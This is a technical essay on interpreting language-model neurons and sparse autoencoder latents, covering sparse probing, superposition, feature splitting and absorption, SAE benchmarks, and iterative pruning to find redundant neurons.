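All the tests so far depend on a dataset in which 20% of the examples are positive, far more than in ordinary text. Suppose only one name in 1,000 in ordinary text belongs to an athlete, and the superposition neurons behave as before. The share of each neuron's activations that are on athletes then falls from a third in the dataset to 0.2% in ordinary text. Even when all five neurons fire together, only about 3% of the names are athletes, although the probe's F1 on the dataset was 0.94. In the union, every activation is still on an athlete.

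The number of neurons a probe seems to need therefore also depends on the dataset. In the superposition example, a probe needs six neurons to reach a precision of 0.9 when 20% of the names belong to athletes, and 14 when 0.1% do. So a curve that levels off at k = 5 can't show that the model uses five neurons for the feature.

Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 1 of Pythia 70M that fires on "prime factors" and on many unrelated phrases. In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Judging by those examples alone, the neuron would seem to detect German words. It's better to sample activations across the whole range, from weak to strong, and to average the activation for each token in the vocabulary.

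The researcher then has to decide whether these activations share a meaning. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted rather than polysemantic if the things it fires on are related, such as knives, forks and spoons. Clustering the examples can show that they fall into several groups, but not whether those groups belong together. The team says this judgment is currently subjective and that a formal definition would be valuable.

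A neuron can seem coherent when it isn't, or incoherent when it is. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. It is also unsurprising for a neuron to seem incoherent. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

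The same post describes a small network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. It can do this with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The network has only two inputs and four neurons, so it doesn't need superposition. But a researcher who varied one input at a time would find a neuron that fires when either x or y is large, and might call it polysemantic because they were describing it in terms of the wrong features.

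*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in a model that processes images and text. The neuron fires on circles, squares, pink and red, which the paper presents as evidence of superposition. The activation maps support the claim that the neuron responds to several things, but circles and squares are both simple shapes, and pink and red are neighbouring colours, so the neuron may represent something broader than any of these labels. One neuron also can't show that a layer has more features than dimensions, as superposition requires.

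The table summarises how the mechanisms would look in clean cases. It includes duplicates, which are neurons that fire on exactly the same examples.

| Mechanism | F1 as k grows | Each neuron alone | Co-activation on positives | Other activations in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Rises | High precision, low recall | Near 0 | Few, or related to one kind |
| Intersection | Rises | Low precision, high recall | Near 1 | Share one condition of the label |
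| Superposition | Rises | Low precision, high recall | Near 1 | Unrelated, and different for each neuron |
| Duplicates | Flat | The same for every neuron | As often as either fires | The same for every neuron |

Five copies of one superposition neuron would have an F1 of 0.50 at every k, because they all have the same false positives. If the copies are noisy, the F1 curve may rise a little as the probe averages out the noise. Comparing which negatives activate each neuron helps distinguish copies from different superposition neurons. In the example, two different superposition neurons fire together on a quarter of the non-athletes, while two copies fire together on half.

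### The neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues believe they found the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They looked for neurons that detect compound words, using 21 whose meanings are quite different from those of their parts. For "social security", they found three neurons in the same layer that fire on the phrase and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on many unrelated inputs, in some cases more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

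This works because unrelated phrases seldom activate all three neurons. A phrase may activate one of them strongly, but the sum then stays below its level for "social security".

There is good reason to expect superposition here, because common phrases vastly outnumber neurons and at most one two-word phrase can end at any token. The team distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model must recognise that another is absent, which a threshold can handle. In simultaneous interference, two features are present at once and the model must distinguish this from one strong feature, which is much harder. Two-word phrases never cause simultaneous interference with each other. The team expects a property like "this text is French" to be harder to store in superposition, because it may depend on many small pieces of evidence and have no sharp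 boundary.

A union of finer features is unlikely to explain the example, since the neurons respond to the same phrase together. The dataset also rules out the most obvious intersection, in which one neuron stands for "social" and another for "security", because phrases such as "social media" or "national security" would then strongly activate at least one of them. Shi and colleagues point out that an intersection of some other finer features is still possible. The neurons' many unrelated activations count against this, though nobody has published a full account of what the neurons respond to.

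Superposition in the strict sense also requires more features than neurons, which can't be established from three neurons. Gurnee and colleagues think the amount of information models store makes it evident. They argue that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons but probably stores information about more people than that, and that adding up the embeddings of the tokens in their names isn't enough to identify all of them. This is plausible for the model as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular feature is in superposition. Shi and colleagues note that the study didn't try to count how many features can be recovered from a layer. It is safer to say that several polysemantic neurons jointly carry "social security".

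### Comparing neurons with random mixtures

A layer with few features could also have polysemantic neurons if the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. In that case, individual neurons should detect phrases no better than random mixtures of neurons do.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, so that every new coordinate was a random mixture of all the neurons. They took the 100 neurons and the 100 mixtures with the largest mean difference, fitted a 1-sparse probe to each, and compared the 50 best F1 scores from each group. They repeated this with five random matrices and averaged the results.

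The neurons did better than the random mixtures. One to five neurons usually stood out for a phrase, but the rest of the top 50 also scored high, another sign that the model may use more neurons than a probe needs. The team says the neurons' real advantage is probably larger, because context clues in the dataset help the mixtures. For example, a passage about pensions is more likely to end in "social security" than in "social media".

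This is good evidence against a simple rotation, but it doesn't help distinguish superposition from a union or an intersection, because neurons would also outperform random mixtures in those cases.

### A fingerprint in the weights

A third line of evidence requires no dataset. Elhage and colleagues observed that a negative bias helps a network in superposition because it pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the nonlinearity removes them. Gurnee and colleagues derived a prediction about weights from this observation.

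They place n features evenly around a circle of radius α and assume that only one is present at a time. A neuron that reads feature i multiplies the input by that feature's own vector and adds a bias b. Its own feature contributes α², and each neighbour on the circle contributes α² cos(2π/n). For the neuron to output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the neighbours,

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

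Every other feature is further away and contributes less, so the nonlinearity sets its output to zero as well. With five features, the radius is about 1.2 and the bias is −0.45. With ten, the radius is 2.3 and the bias is −4.2. More crowded features therefore need larger weights and a more negative bias. The team combined the two by multiplying the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias, which gives −0.54 for five features and −9.7 for ten. (The paper's formula for this product is actually the formula for b alone, but both fall as n grows.)

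In all the Pythia models, the early layers differed strikingly from the rest in the direction the team predicted. They suggested, based on this and the phrase neurons, that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than later ones.

The paper acknowledges that large weights and negative biases don't prove superposition, since other causes could produce them and some forms of superposition might not. Its construction also has one neuron for every feature and stores the features in two dimensions of the residual stream, so strictly speaking it isn't about superposition among neurons.

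Later evidence from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) gives more reason for caution. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they compared GPT-2 models trained from different random weights, without using probes, to find neurons that fire on the same inputs in each model. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met their standard. These neurons typically had large weights and strongly negative biases compared with others in the same layer. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, a pattern the researchers expect of monosemantic neurons. The monosemantic neurons in the small networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) also had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases.

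This doesn't directly contradict the Pythia result, which compares layers with one another. But a strongly negative bias keeps a neuron inactive most of the time, which is useful both for filtering out interference and for detecting one rare feature. The weight statistic can suggest which layers to examine more closely, but it can't establish whether "athlete" is a union.

### The athlete neurons

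Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that respond to particular kinds of athlete, as a union would require. They used the names of athletes from five sports: American football, association football, baseball, basketball and ice hockey. For each sport, its players made up 20% of the dataset and athletes from the other four made up the rest.

To see what else these neurons responded to, the team averaged their activations for each token in the vocabulary. Most were neurons for a sport in general. The baseball neuron, for example, would be active on words about baseball as well as on players' names. The ice hockey neuron was an exception and seemed to respond to Canada.

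This could happen because the negatives were all athletes, so they included no baseball text without a player's name and probably few Canadians outside ice hockey. A neuron for baseball in general and a neuron for Canada could therefore both do well on this dataset. The missing negatives also affect which features make up the union.

The neurons still divide athletes roughly by sport, so calling "athlete" a union remains reasonable, but the division doesn't follow the labels exactly. Turning down the ice hockey neuron might affect what the model writes about Toronto, and a monitor that relied on it could miss a Swedish player. The example also shows why precision in ordinary text isn't enough on its own to tell a union from superposition. Most of what activates a baseball neuron isn't an athlete's name, which could be mistaken for superposition, but all of it is about baseball.

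### Describing a neuron with a logical formula

Reading examples by hand is slow and leaves a lot to the reader's imagination. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated part of it by searching for a logical formula that matches when a neuron fires. The formula combines labels with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They score it by intersection over union (IoU):

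IoU = inputs where the neuron fires and the formula is true / inputs where either holds

F1 can be calculated from IoU as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). In the worked example, the formula "baseball player" matches its union neuron with an IoU of 1, while "athlete" matches a superposition neuron with an IoU of only 0.33. The search could improve the second match only by adding the other things that activate the neuron to the formula.

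Trying every formula would take too long, so the method starts with single labels, keeps the ten best, extends each with another label, and again keeps the ten best. Mu and Andreas applied this search to 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, using 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours. They counted a neuron as firing only in the top 0.5% of its activations.

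Like the athlete neurons, one neuron represented something broader than its first label. Its best single label was "bullring", but longer formulas showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Across all the neurons, the mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. An IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only about 0.18, so the formulas leave most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

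Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic. For 28 of the 88, the labels in the formula looked unrelated. For instance, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Someone who read only the formulas might have called 68 of the 128 neurons (53%) polysemantic.

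They also applied the method to a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The labels were common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. Some neurons followed simple rules, such as firing when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. The formulas kept improving beyond 30 terms, but formulas that long are hard to read as descriptions of anything.

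The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas don't validate their explanations, and that a match between inputs and activations doesn't show how the neuron affects the output. The first objection seems a little harsh, since Mu and Andreas did use the formulas to design inputs that changed the models' predictions. The second applies to every test described so far, because they all examine what activates a neuron rather than its effect on the output.

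Later work has improved the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds separate formulas for different ranges of a neuron's activation. This matters for diagnosing superposition because a neuron may look coherent at its strongest activations but respond to something else at moderate ones. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) finds formulas guaranteed to be the best available, whereas the step-by-step search can miss the best formula by discarding its beginning too early.

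Someone with a k-sparse probe could run such a search on each selected neuron, using a broad corpus with many labels. Formulas like "baseball player OR stadium OR innings" and "basketball player OR dunk OR rebound" would suggest a union of finer features. If every formula contained "athlete" alongside a different list of unrelated phrases, superposition would be more likely. Even the best possible formula can use only the labels in the corpus, so a person still has to recognise features without a label, such as the vertical rails.

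## How fine a feature should be, and what sparse autoencoders add

Whether "athlete" counts as a union depends on the labels. A researcher who labels the same names by sport finds one neuron for each label and no union, even though the model hasn't changed. One could therefore object that "coarse" and "fine" describe only the researcher's labels, and that no single level of detail is the right one for the model.

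### A code without a neuron for red

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a similar problem using coloured shapes, an example Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, only one object appears at a time, and each neuron is either on or off. In a local code, each of 16 neurons stands for one combination, such as a red circle. In a semi-local code, four neurons stand for colours and four for shapes, so a red circle turns on two of the eight. A highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because they have 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns, one for each combination.

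A linear probe can detect "red" perfectly in the local code by adding up the four neurons for red objects. If all combinations are equally common, a probe's F1 is 0.40 with one of these neurons, 0.67 with two, 0.86 with three and 1.00 with all four. But no single neuron stands for red, and Olah thinks we shouldn't say that this code has a "red" feature.

An advantage of the local code is that a neuron in the next layer can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The semi-local code, which has a red neuron, doesn't allow this, for the same reason that a neuron can't recognise particular athletes by adding up first names and surnames.

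Activations in one layer can't fully settle whether the model has a "red" feature. If a neuron in the next layer adds up the four red neurons, the model does group red objects together, but one layer later. If all later layers use the four neurons separately, only the researcher's probe combines them into "red".

### Composition and superposition compete for capacity

The choice of features also affects whether a layer is in superposition. The semi-local code has eight neurons. If we count colours and shapes as separate features, there are eight features and no superposition. If we count each coloured shape as a feature, there are 16, which is more than the number of neurons, so the layer is in superposition. Olah avoids this result by treating a red circle as a composition of two features, but that requires choosing the level of detail first.

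Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. With m on-off neurons, a layer has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, there are 2^n combinations, and each needs its own pattern, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature occurs at a time, the layer can represent up to 2^m of them. Four neurons can therefore represent four features that combine freely, or 16 that never occur together. But a linear probe can't generally read a colour or a shape from the second, denser code.

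Most real cases lie between these extremes. If there are 100 features and at most two are active at once, there are 5,051 possible combinations, and 13 neurons have enough patterns for them all, although a linear probe would need more neurons to read the features. Thorpe's fourth code, which he calls semi-distributed, is also an intermediate case. Neurons A and B together might mean green while D and E together mean square, so colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes.

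### Larger models can split a neuron

The right level of detail for a feature seems to depend on the model as well as the labels. Gurnee and colleagues used the same labels across their seven Pythia models and shrank probes from 256 neurons to one. On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models, especially features for programming languages and facts about people. The number needed changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

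The team suggests that larger models learn rarer features, some of which get their own neurons, and that they can also split a neuron into several finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals (the label ALL_CAPS), while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A 1-sparse probe would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in more detail. The explanation is plausible, but the team doesn't report finding the separate neurons.

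Splitting makes it risky to reuse a probing dataset on a model of a different size. Suppose nearly all the capitals in the dataset are abbreviations. The probe finds a neuron for capitals in general in the small model, but it may find the abbreviation neuron in the large one and score just as well. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that both models have the same neuron.

### Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

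Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find candidate features before anyone supplies labels, but how fine those features are depends partly on two settings a researcher chooses. One is the SAE's width, which is its number of latents. The other is its sparsity, usually measured as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A researcher can fit a k-sparse probe to SAE latents just as she would to neurons. If the latents were the model's own units, the number she needed would show how well her label matched them. Because width and sparsity affect how fine the latents are, that number can also reflect her choice of settings.

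In feature splitting, one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several finer latents in a wider one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using the first letters of words, because nobody would dispute those labels. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. For each letter, they trained an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream at that word. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for latents that detect the same letters.

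To detect splitting, they fitted k-sparse probes to the latents, with k from 1 to 15, and looked for a jump in F1:

F1 with k + 1 latents − F1 with k latents > 0.03

For the letter L in one SAE, F1 rose by about 0.08 when the probe gained a second latent, and by less than 0.01 with each latent after that. One of the first two latents fired on tokens starting with lowercase l and the other on tokens starting with uppercase L. For N, F1 hardly changed. The team found any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well.

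This is still an accuracy curve, so a jump could also come from superposition or an intersection. Chanin and colleagues identified the split in L by looking at what activated each latent. The threshold also misses small pieces. If a latent detects a letter with perfect precision and 90% recall, its F1 is 0.947. A second latent that supplies another 1% of the examples raises F1 only to 0.953.

### How absorption leaves holes

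Small pieces like this matter. In layer 3, one SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the ordinary probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens fired instead.

The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the ordinary "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have.

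Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this part of the latent. Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent's output, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model seems to spell "short" using the same S direction as for other words, while the SAE splits that direction between two latents. This is called feature absorption: a specific latent takes over part of a general feature, and the general latent stops firing for that part.

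The sparsity penalty makes absorption worthwhile. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Let δ measure absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

| Latent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | a − δc | a |
| Short | c | c + δa |

For any other word starting with S, the stream contains a, so the first latent fires at strength 1 and the reconstruction is correct. For "short", the stream contains a + c. The first latent fires at 1 − δ and the second at 1, so the reconstruction is

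(1 − δ)a + (c + δa) = a + c

This is also correct for any value of δ. But the total activation on "short" is 2 − δ, so a penalty on activation is lowest at δ = 1, where the S latent doesn't fire. If SAE training holds the writing vectors at length 1, the "short" latent has to fire at √2 (about 1.41) to write c + a, which is still less than the total of 2 at δ = 0.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, absorption appeared. If the general feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes fired weakly rather than not at all, which they call partial absorption. This also happened when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

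The same thing could happen with "athlete". Every baseball player is an athlete, so an "athlete" latent could fail to activate on famous players who have their own latents. A probe would then need several latents, which would look like a union of features even if the model represents "athlete" as a single direction. The gaps would depend on which players have their own latents, so a monitor relying on the "athlete" latent could miss the most famous ones.

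### How much absorption there is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues took words on which all of a letter's main latents were silent but the ordinary probe was right. They counted a word as absorbed if switching off one other latent hurt the model's answer much more than switching off any of the rest (by at least 1.0 in their score for the answer). That latent also had to have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. Then

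absorption rate = absorbed words / words the ordinary probe correctly assigns to the letter

Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Changing the width or sparsity reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb the feature. It also works only up to layer 17, because by about layer 18 the model has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

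*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, adapted the measure to include those missing cases and to work at every layer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used this benchmark on Gemma-2-2B and reports average absorption scores for SAEs of 36.3 in layer 10, 33.1 in layer 14 and 26.3 in layer 18, apparently in percent. The scores had a wide spread, about 20 points on either side of each average. Transcoders scored somewhat lower in layers 10 and 14 but 53.3 in layer 18, so they don't reliably solve the problem.

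These figures are for first letters, where every word belongs to exactly one general category and nearly every token could have its own latent. Absorption may be less common for other features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, leaves out the absorption score because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not measure overall quality.

Chanin and colleagues also found that sparser SAEs tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while denser SAEs tended to have the reverse. A latent's precision and recall may therefore reflect how the SAE was trained rather than how fine the model's own feature is.

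### Do latents make better probes?

SAEBench includes a sparse-probing test. For each labelled concept, Karvonen and colleagues select latents by mean difference and fit a probe to one, two or five of them. They focus on probes with one latent because these are the easiest to interpret. They applied the benchmark to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores for both sparse probing and absorption, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than other designs. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the activations on its own. This encourages the smallest dictionary to keep general features whole. The result suggests better training can make latents fit human labels more closely, but it doesn't show that those labels match the features the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues also report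 that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a more demanding comparison. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, using either 16 or 128 SAE latents. Their baselines on the ordinary activations included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its AUC on test data. This tests whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has the baselines.

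With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them as candidates slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help when examples were scarce or the classes unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, an SAE probe also showed no benefit over logistic regression in a direct comparison.

An apparent advantage for SAEs shrank when the baselines improved. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, letting the probes use each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

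One of the failures shows that a latent can be finer than its description. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, and its automatic description mentioned living rooms. On text translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it was apparently a latent for the English phrase. Testing on English text alone couldn't have revealed this, just as testing a neuron only on abbreviations can't reveal that it ignores other text in capitals.

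These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs just to improve a classifier. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs help find features, because the baselines could use the whole residual stream, while a sparse probe has to find a small set of units. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't compare latents with MLP neurons at the same k. They also point out that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

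### Is there one correct set of units?

If SAEs found the model's own features, a wide enough SAE should find all of them, and widening it further should add no new ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

To test completeness, researchers moved latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. A latent that improved the narrow SAE's reconstruction had supplied missing information, while one that made it worse had duplicated something already there. An SAE with 768 latents was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in a wider SAE had no close counterpart in it. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure".

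But widening an SAE may also replace simple units with compound ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active for every object. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution. The two solutions are Thorpe's semi-local and local codes, but here the SAE's width can affect which one is learned, even if the model stays the same.

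"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents combine simpler features by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and typically represented each latent with about four of them. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

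The unit for words starting with E looks much like absorption, with the Einstein latent representing the first letter in place of the first-letter latent. If so, it is evidence about SAE training and not necessarily about how the model represents Einstein. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the writing vectors, so the parts may not capture everything in a latent. Even if a vector can be written as a sum of meaningful parts, the model may not use those parts separately.

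Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that suits the task. The evidence covers only two language models and no very large SAEs, but it undermines the hope that widening an SAE will eventually reveal the one correct list of features.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, keep the ideal of one latent per concept but define a latent as monosemantic relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts has to omit or merge some concepts, while one with more will have some latents that are unused or duplicate others. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the concepts for a real language model, so any evidence of monosemanticity depends on the level of detail the researcher chose.

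They also evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents responsible for the largest share of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In the typical SAE, which has thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. An average over all latents can therefore understate both problems. Someone who probes latents should check both how well the selected ones match the label and how strongly they usually fire.

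### Does the model have a preferred level?

The best evidence that a model uses a particular level of detail comes from intervening on it. For example, an SAE can describe the word "short" with one latent or two and reconstruct the activations either way. But in the experiment with "short", the effect on spelling depended on the S direction, so a description that gave every word its own unrelated unit would leave out a direction the model uses.

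A similar experiment could test whether a model uses "athlete" or the separate sports. A researcher could replace the baseball neuron's contribution with an equally strong one from the basketball neuron. If the model still treats the person as an athlete and nothing else changes, the later layers are using the broad feature. If the model now names basketball as the person's sport, the later layers are using the features for individual sports. The second result seems more likely for questions about sport, because the baseball neuron in *Fact Finding* pushed the model's answer towards baseball.

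SAEBench includes a test based on the same principle, called RAVEL. It changes selected latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether the model still gives French as the language spoken there. If this works, the model can use the city's country and language separately, and a single "facts about Paris" feature would be too coarse. If it fails, the reason may be that the SAE's latents mix facts that the model keeps separate.

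The main difficulty is that these experiments test one output at a time. The same five sport neurons could help one attention head predict the sport and another predict phrases that fit any athlete, such as "career statistics". The model would then be using both levels, the individual sport and athletes in general, so neither would be the only real one. A local code allows this because later neurons can read its units separately or in any group.

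This makes a single correct level of detail for the whole model unlikely, but the level isn't only the researcher's choice. The researcher chooses the label and the output to test, but the model determines whether the swap from baseball to basketball changes that output. A claim that "athlete" is a union of sports is therefore most useful when it specifies the model, layer and output for which the difference between sports matters.

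## Finding redundant neurons by iterative pruning

Even after a researcher has chosen a layer and a label, a sparse probe can miss relevant neurons. It selects the smallest set of neurons that predicts the label well, so it tends to leave out neurons that duplicate the information in those selected. One way to find the missing neurons is iterative pruning, which removes the selected neurons from the candidates and fits the probe again.

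### Why a sparse probe skips duplicates

Suppose two neurons, A and A′, both have separation δ, so each one's mean activations on positive and negative examples are δ standard deviations apart. Within each class, their activations also vary for other reasons. Call this variation noise, and let ρ be the correlation between A's noise and A′'s. Adding the two activations puts the class means 2δ apart. The noise in the sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2ρ, so the separation of the pair is

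2δ / √(2 + 2ρ) = δ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

This is the earlier formula for pooling evidence from n layers, with n = 2. If δ = 3 and the two classes are equally common, A alone is right 93.3% of the time. How much A′ adds depends on ρ:

| Noise correlation ρ | Separation of the pair | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 95.8% |
| 0.95 | 3.04 | 93.6% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 93.3% |

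We can add a third neuron, B, with δ = 1 and noise independent of the others'. B alone is a poor detector, with 69.1% accuracy. But because its noise is independent, the squared separations add, so A and B together have a separation of √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 and an accuracy of 94.3%. If A′ is a near-copy of A with ρ = 0.95, adding it to A gives only 93.6%. A 2-sparse probe therefore keeps B and drops A′, even though A′ is as good a detector as A.

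It could just as well have dropped A, since A′ and B together also reach 94.3%. In a real dataset, one of the two copies will do slightly better by chance, and the probe will return that one with no sign that the other was an alternative.

Methods that score neurons one at a time have the opposite fault. They rank A and A′ at the top and choose that pair, at 93.6%, over the better pair of A and B. They also miss neurons that are useful only in combination. Suppose neuron C has the same mean in both classes, so its own separation is zero, but its noise has a correlation of 0.6 with A's. A probe can subtract some of C from A to cancel part of the noise, which raises the separation to

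δ / √(1 − ρ²) = 3 / 0.8 = 3.75

and the accuracy to 97.0%. Scored alone, C would come last.

### The procedure

Gurnee and colleagues name iterative pruning as the remedy but don't spell out the steps. A workable version is:

1. Choose a pool of candidate neurons and a number k, and set some examples aside for testing.
2. Fit a k-sparse probe to the pool.
3. Record the neurons it selected and its score on the test examples.
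4. Remove those neurons from the pool.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score is no better than a baseline.

The researcher only shortens the list of neurons that the probe may use. The model itself stays as it was.

The table shows the result for a pool with A, A′, B and many neurons that carry no information about the label.

| Round | Selected with k = 1 | Accuracy | Selected with k = 2 | Accuracy |
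|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 93.3% | A and B | 94.3% |
| 2 | A′ | 93.3% | A′ and an uninformative neuron | 93.3% |
| 3 | B | 69.1% | Two uninformative neurons | 50% |
| 4 | An uninformative neuron | 50% | | |

Both versions recover A′ in the second round. A high score in that round shows that the information is still available without A, but not that A′ is a copy of A, because a neuron whose noise was completely independent of A's would also score 93.3%. Fitting a probe to both neurons together can distinguish the two cases. An accuracy near 93.6% means that the neurons mostly repeat each other, while 98.3% means that each contributes evidence of its own.

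### Choosing the settings

With k = 1, the procedure just ranks neurons by their individual scores, because each round removes the best one remaining. It would never record C. With a large k, each round removes several copies at once, along with neurons that contribute nothing. A reasonable compromise is the k at which the accuracy curve levels off.

Before recording a neuron, the researcher can refit the probe without it and check that the score falls. If the score doesn't fall, the neuron should go back into the pool, since the score may have held up only because the same probe contained a copy of that neuron.

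Removing whole sets also makes later neurons look worse than they are. In the k = 2 run, round 1 removed B along with A, so the round 2 probe could not pair A′ with B. The drop from 94.3% to 93.3% reflects the loss of B. Replacing A with A′ in the first probe would show that the two are interchangeable.

The filter that narrows the pool can end the procedure too early. If it keeps 50 neurons and k = 8, only two are left after six rounds, whatever the rest of the layer contains. It is safer to reapply the filter after each round to every neuron in the layer that hasn't been pruned. A duplicate may also be in another layer, and only a pool that covers several layers can include it.

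Two baselines are useful for the stopping rule. One is the score of k randomly chosen neurons, which is also the baseline for an accuracy curve. The other is the score after shuffling the training labels and rerunning the whole procedure, which shows what to expect when there is nothing to find.

These baselines can lead to very different lists. Since even random neurons do better than guessing, a researcher who continues until the scores match those for shuffled labels may prune much of the layer. Stopping at the random-neuron baseline gives a shorter list of neurons that predict the label unusually well, but it can still be long. For compound words, one to five neurons usually stood out, but the rest of the 50 best still had high F1 scores, so a researcher using k = 1 could keep recording neurons for dozens of rounds after the early drop in score.

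A stopping rule based on statistical significance also has the problem of depending on the size of the dataset. A neuron with δ = 0.2 has an accuracy of 54%. With 200 test examples, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so 54% can't be distinguished from chance. With 20,000 examples, it is about 0.35 points, and the same neuron is clearly better than chance. The larger dataset therefore yields more "important" neurons from the same model. Setting a minimum score in advance helps.

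### Stability over resamples

A researcher can also repeat the selection on random resamples of the examples and compare the results. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity of two sets:

Jaccard = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

Suppose each resample yields either {A, B} or {A′, B}, with equal probability. Two identical sets have a similarity of 1 and two different sets have a similarity of 1/3, so the average is 0.67. The selection looks unstable even though every run finds the same information. If the researcher compares all the neurons collected over several rounds, every resample gives A, A′ and B, and the similarity is 1.

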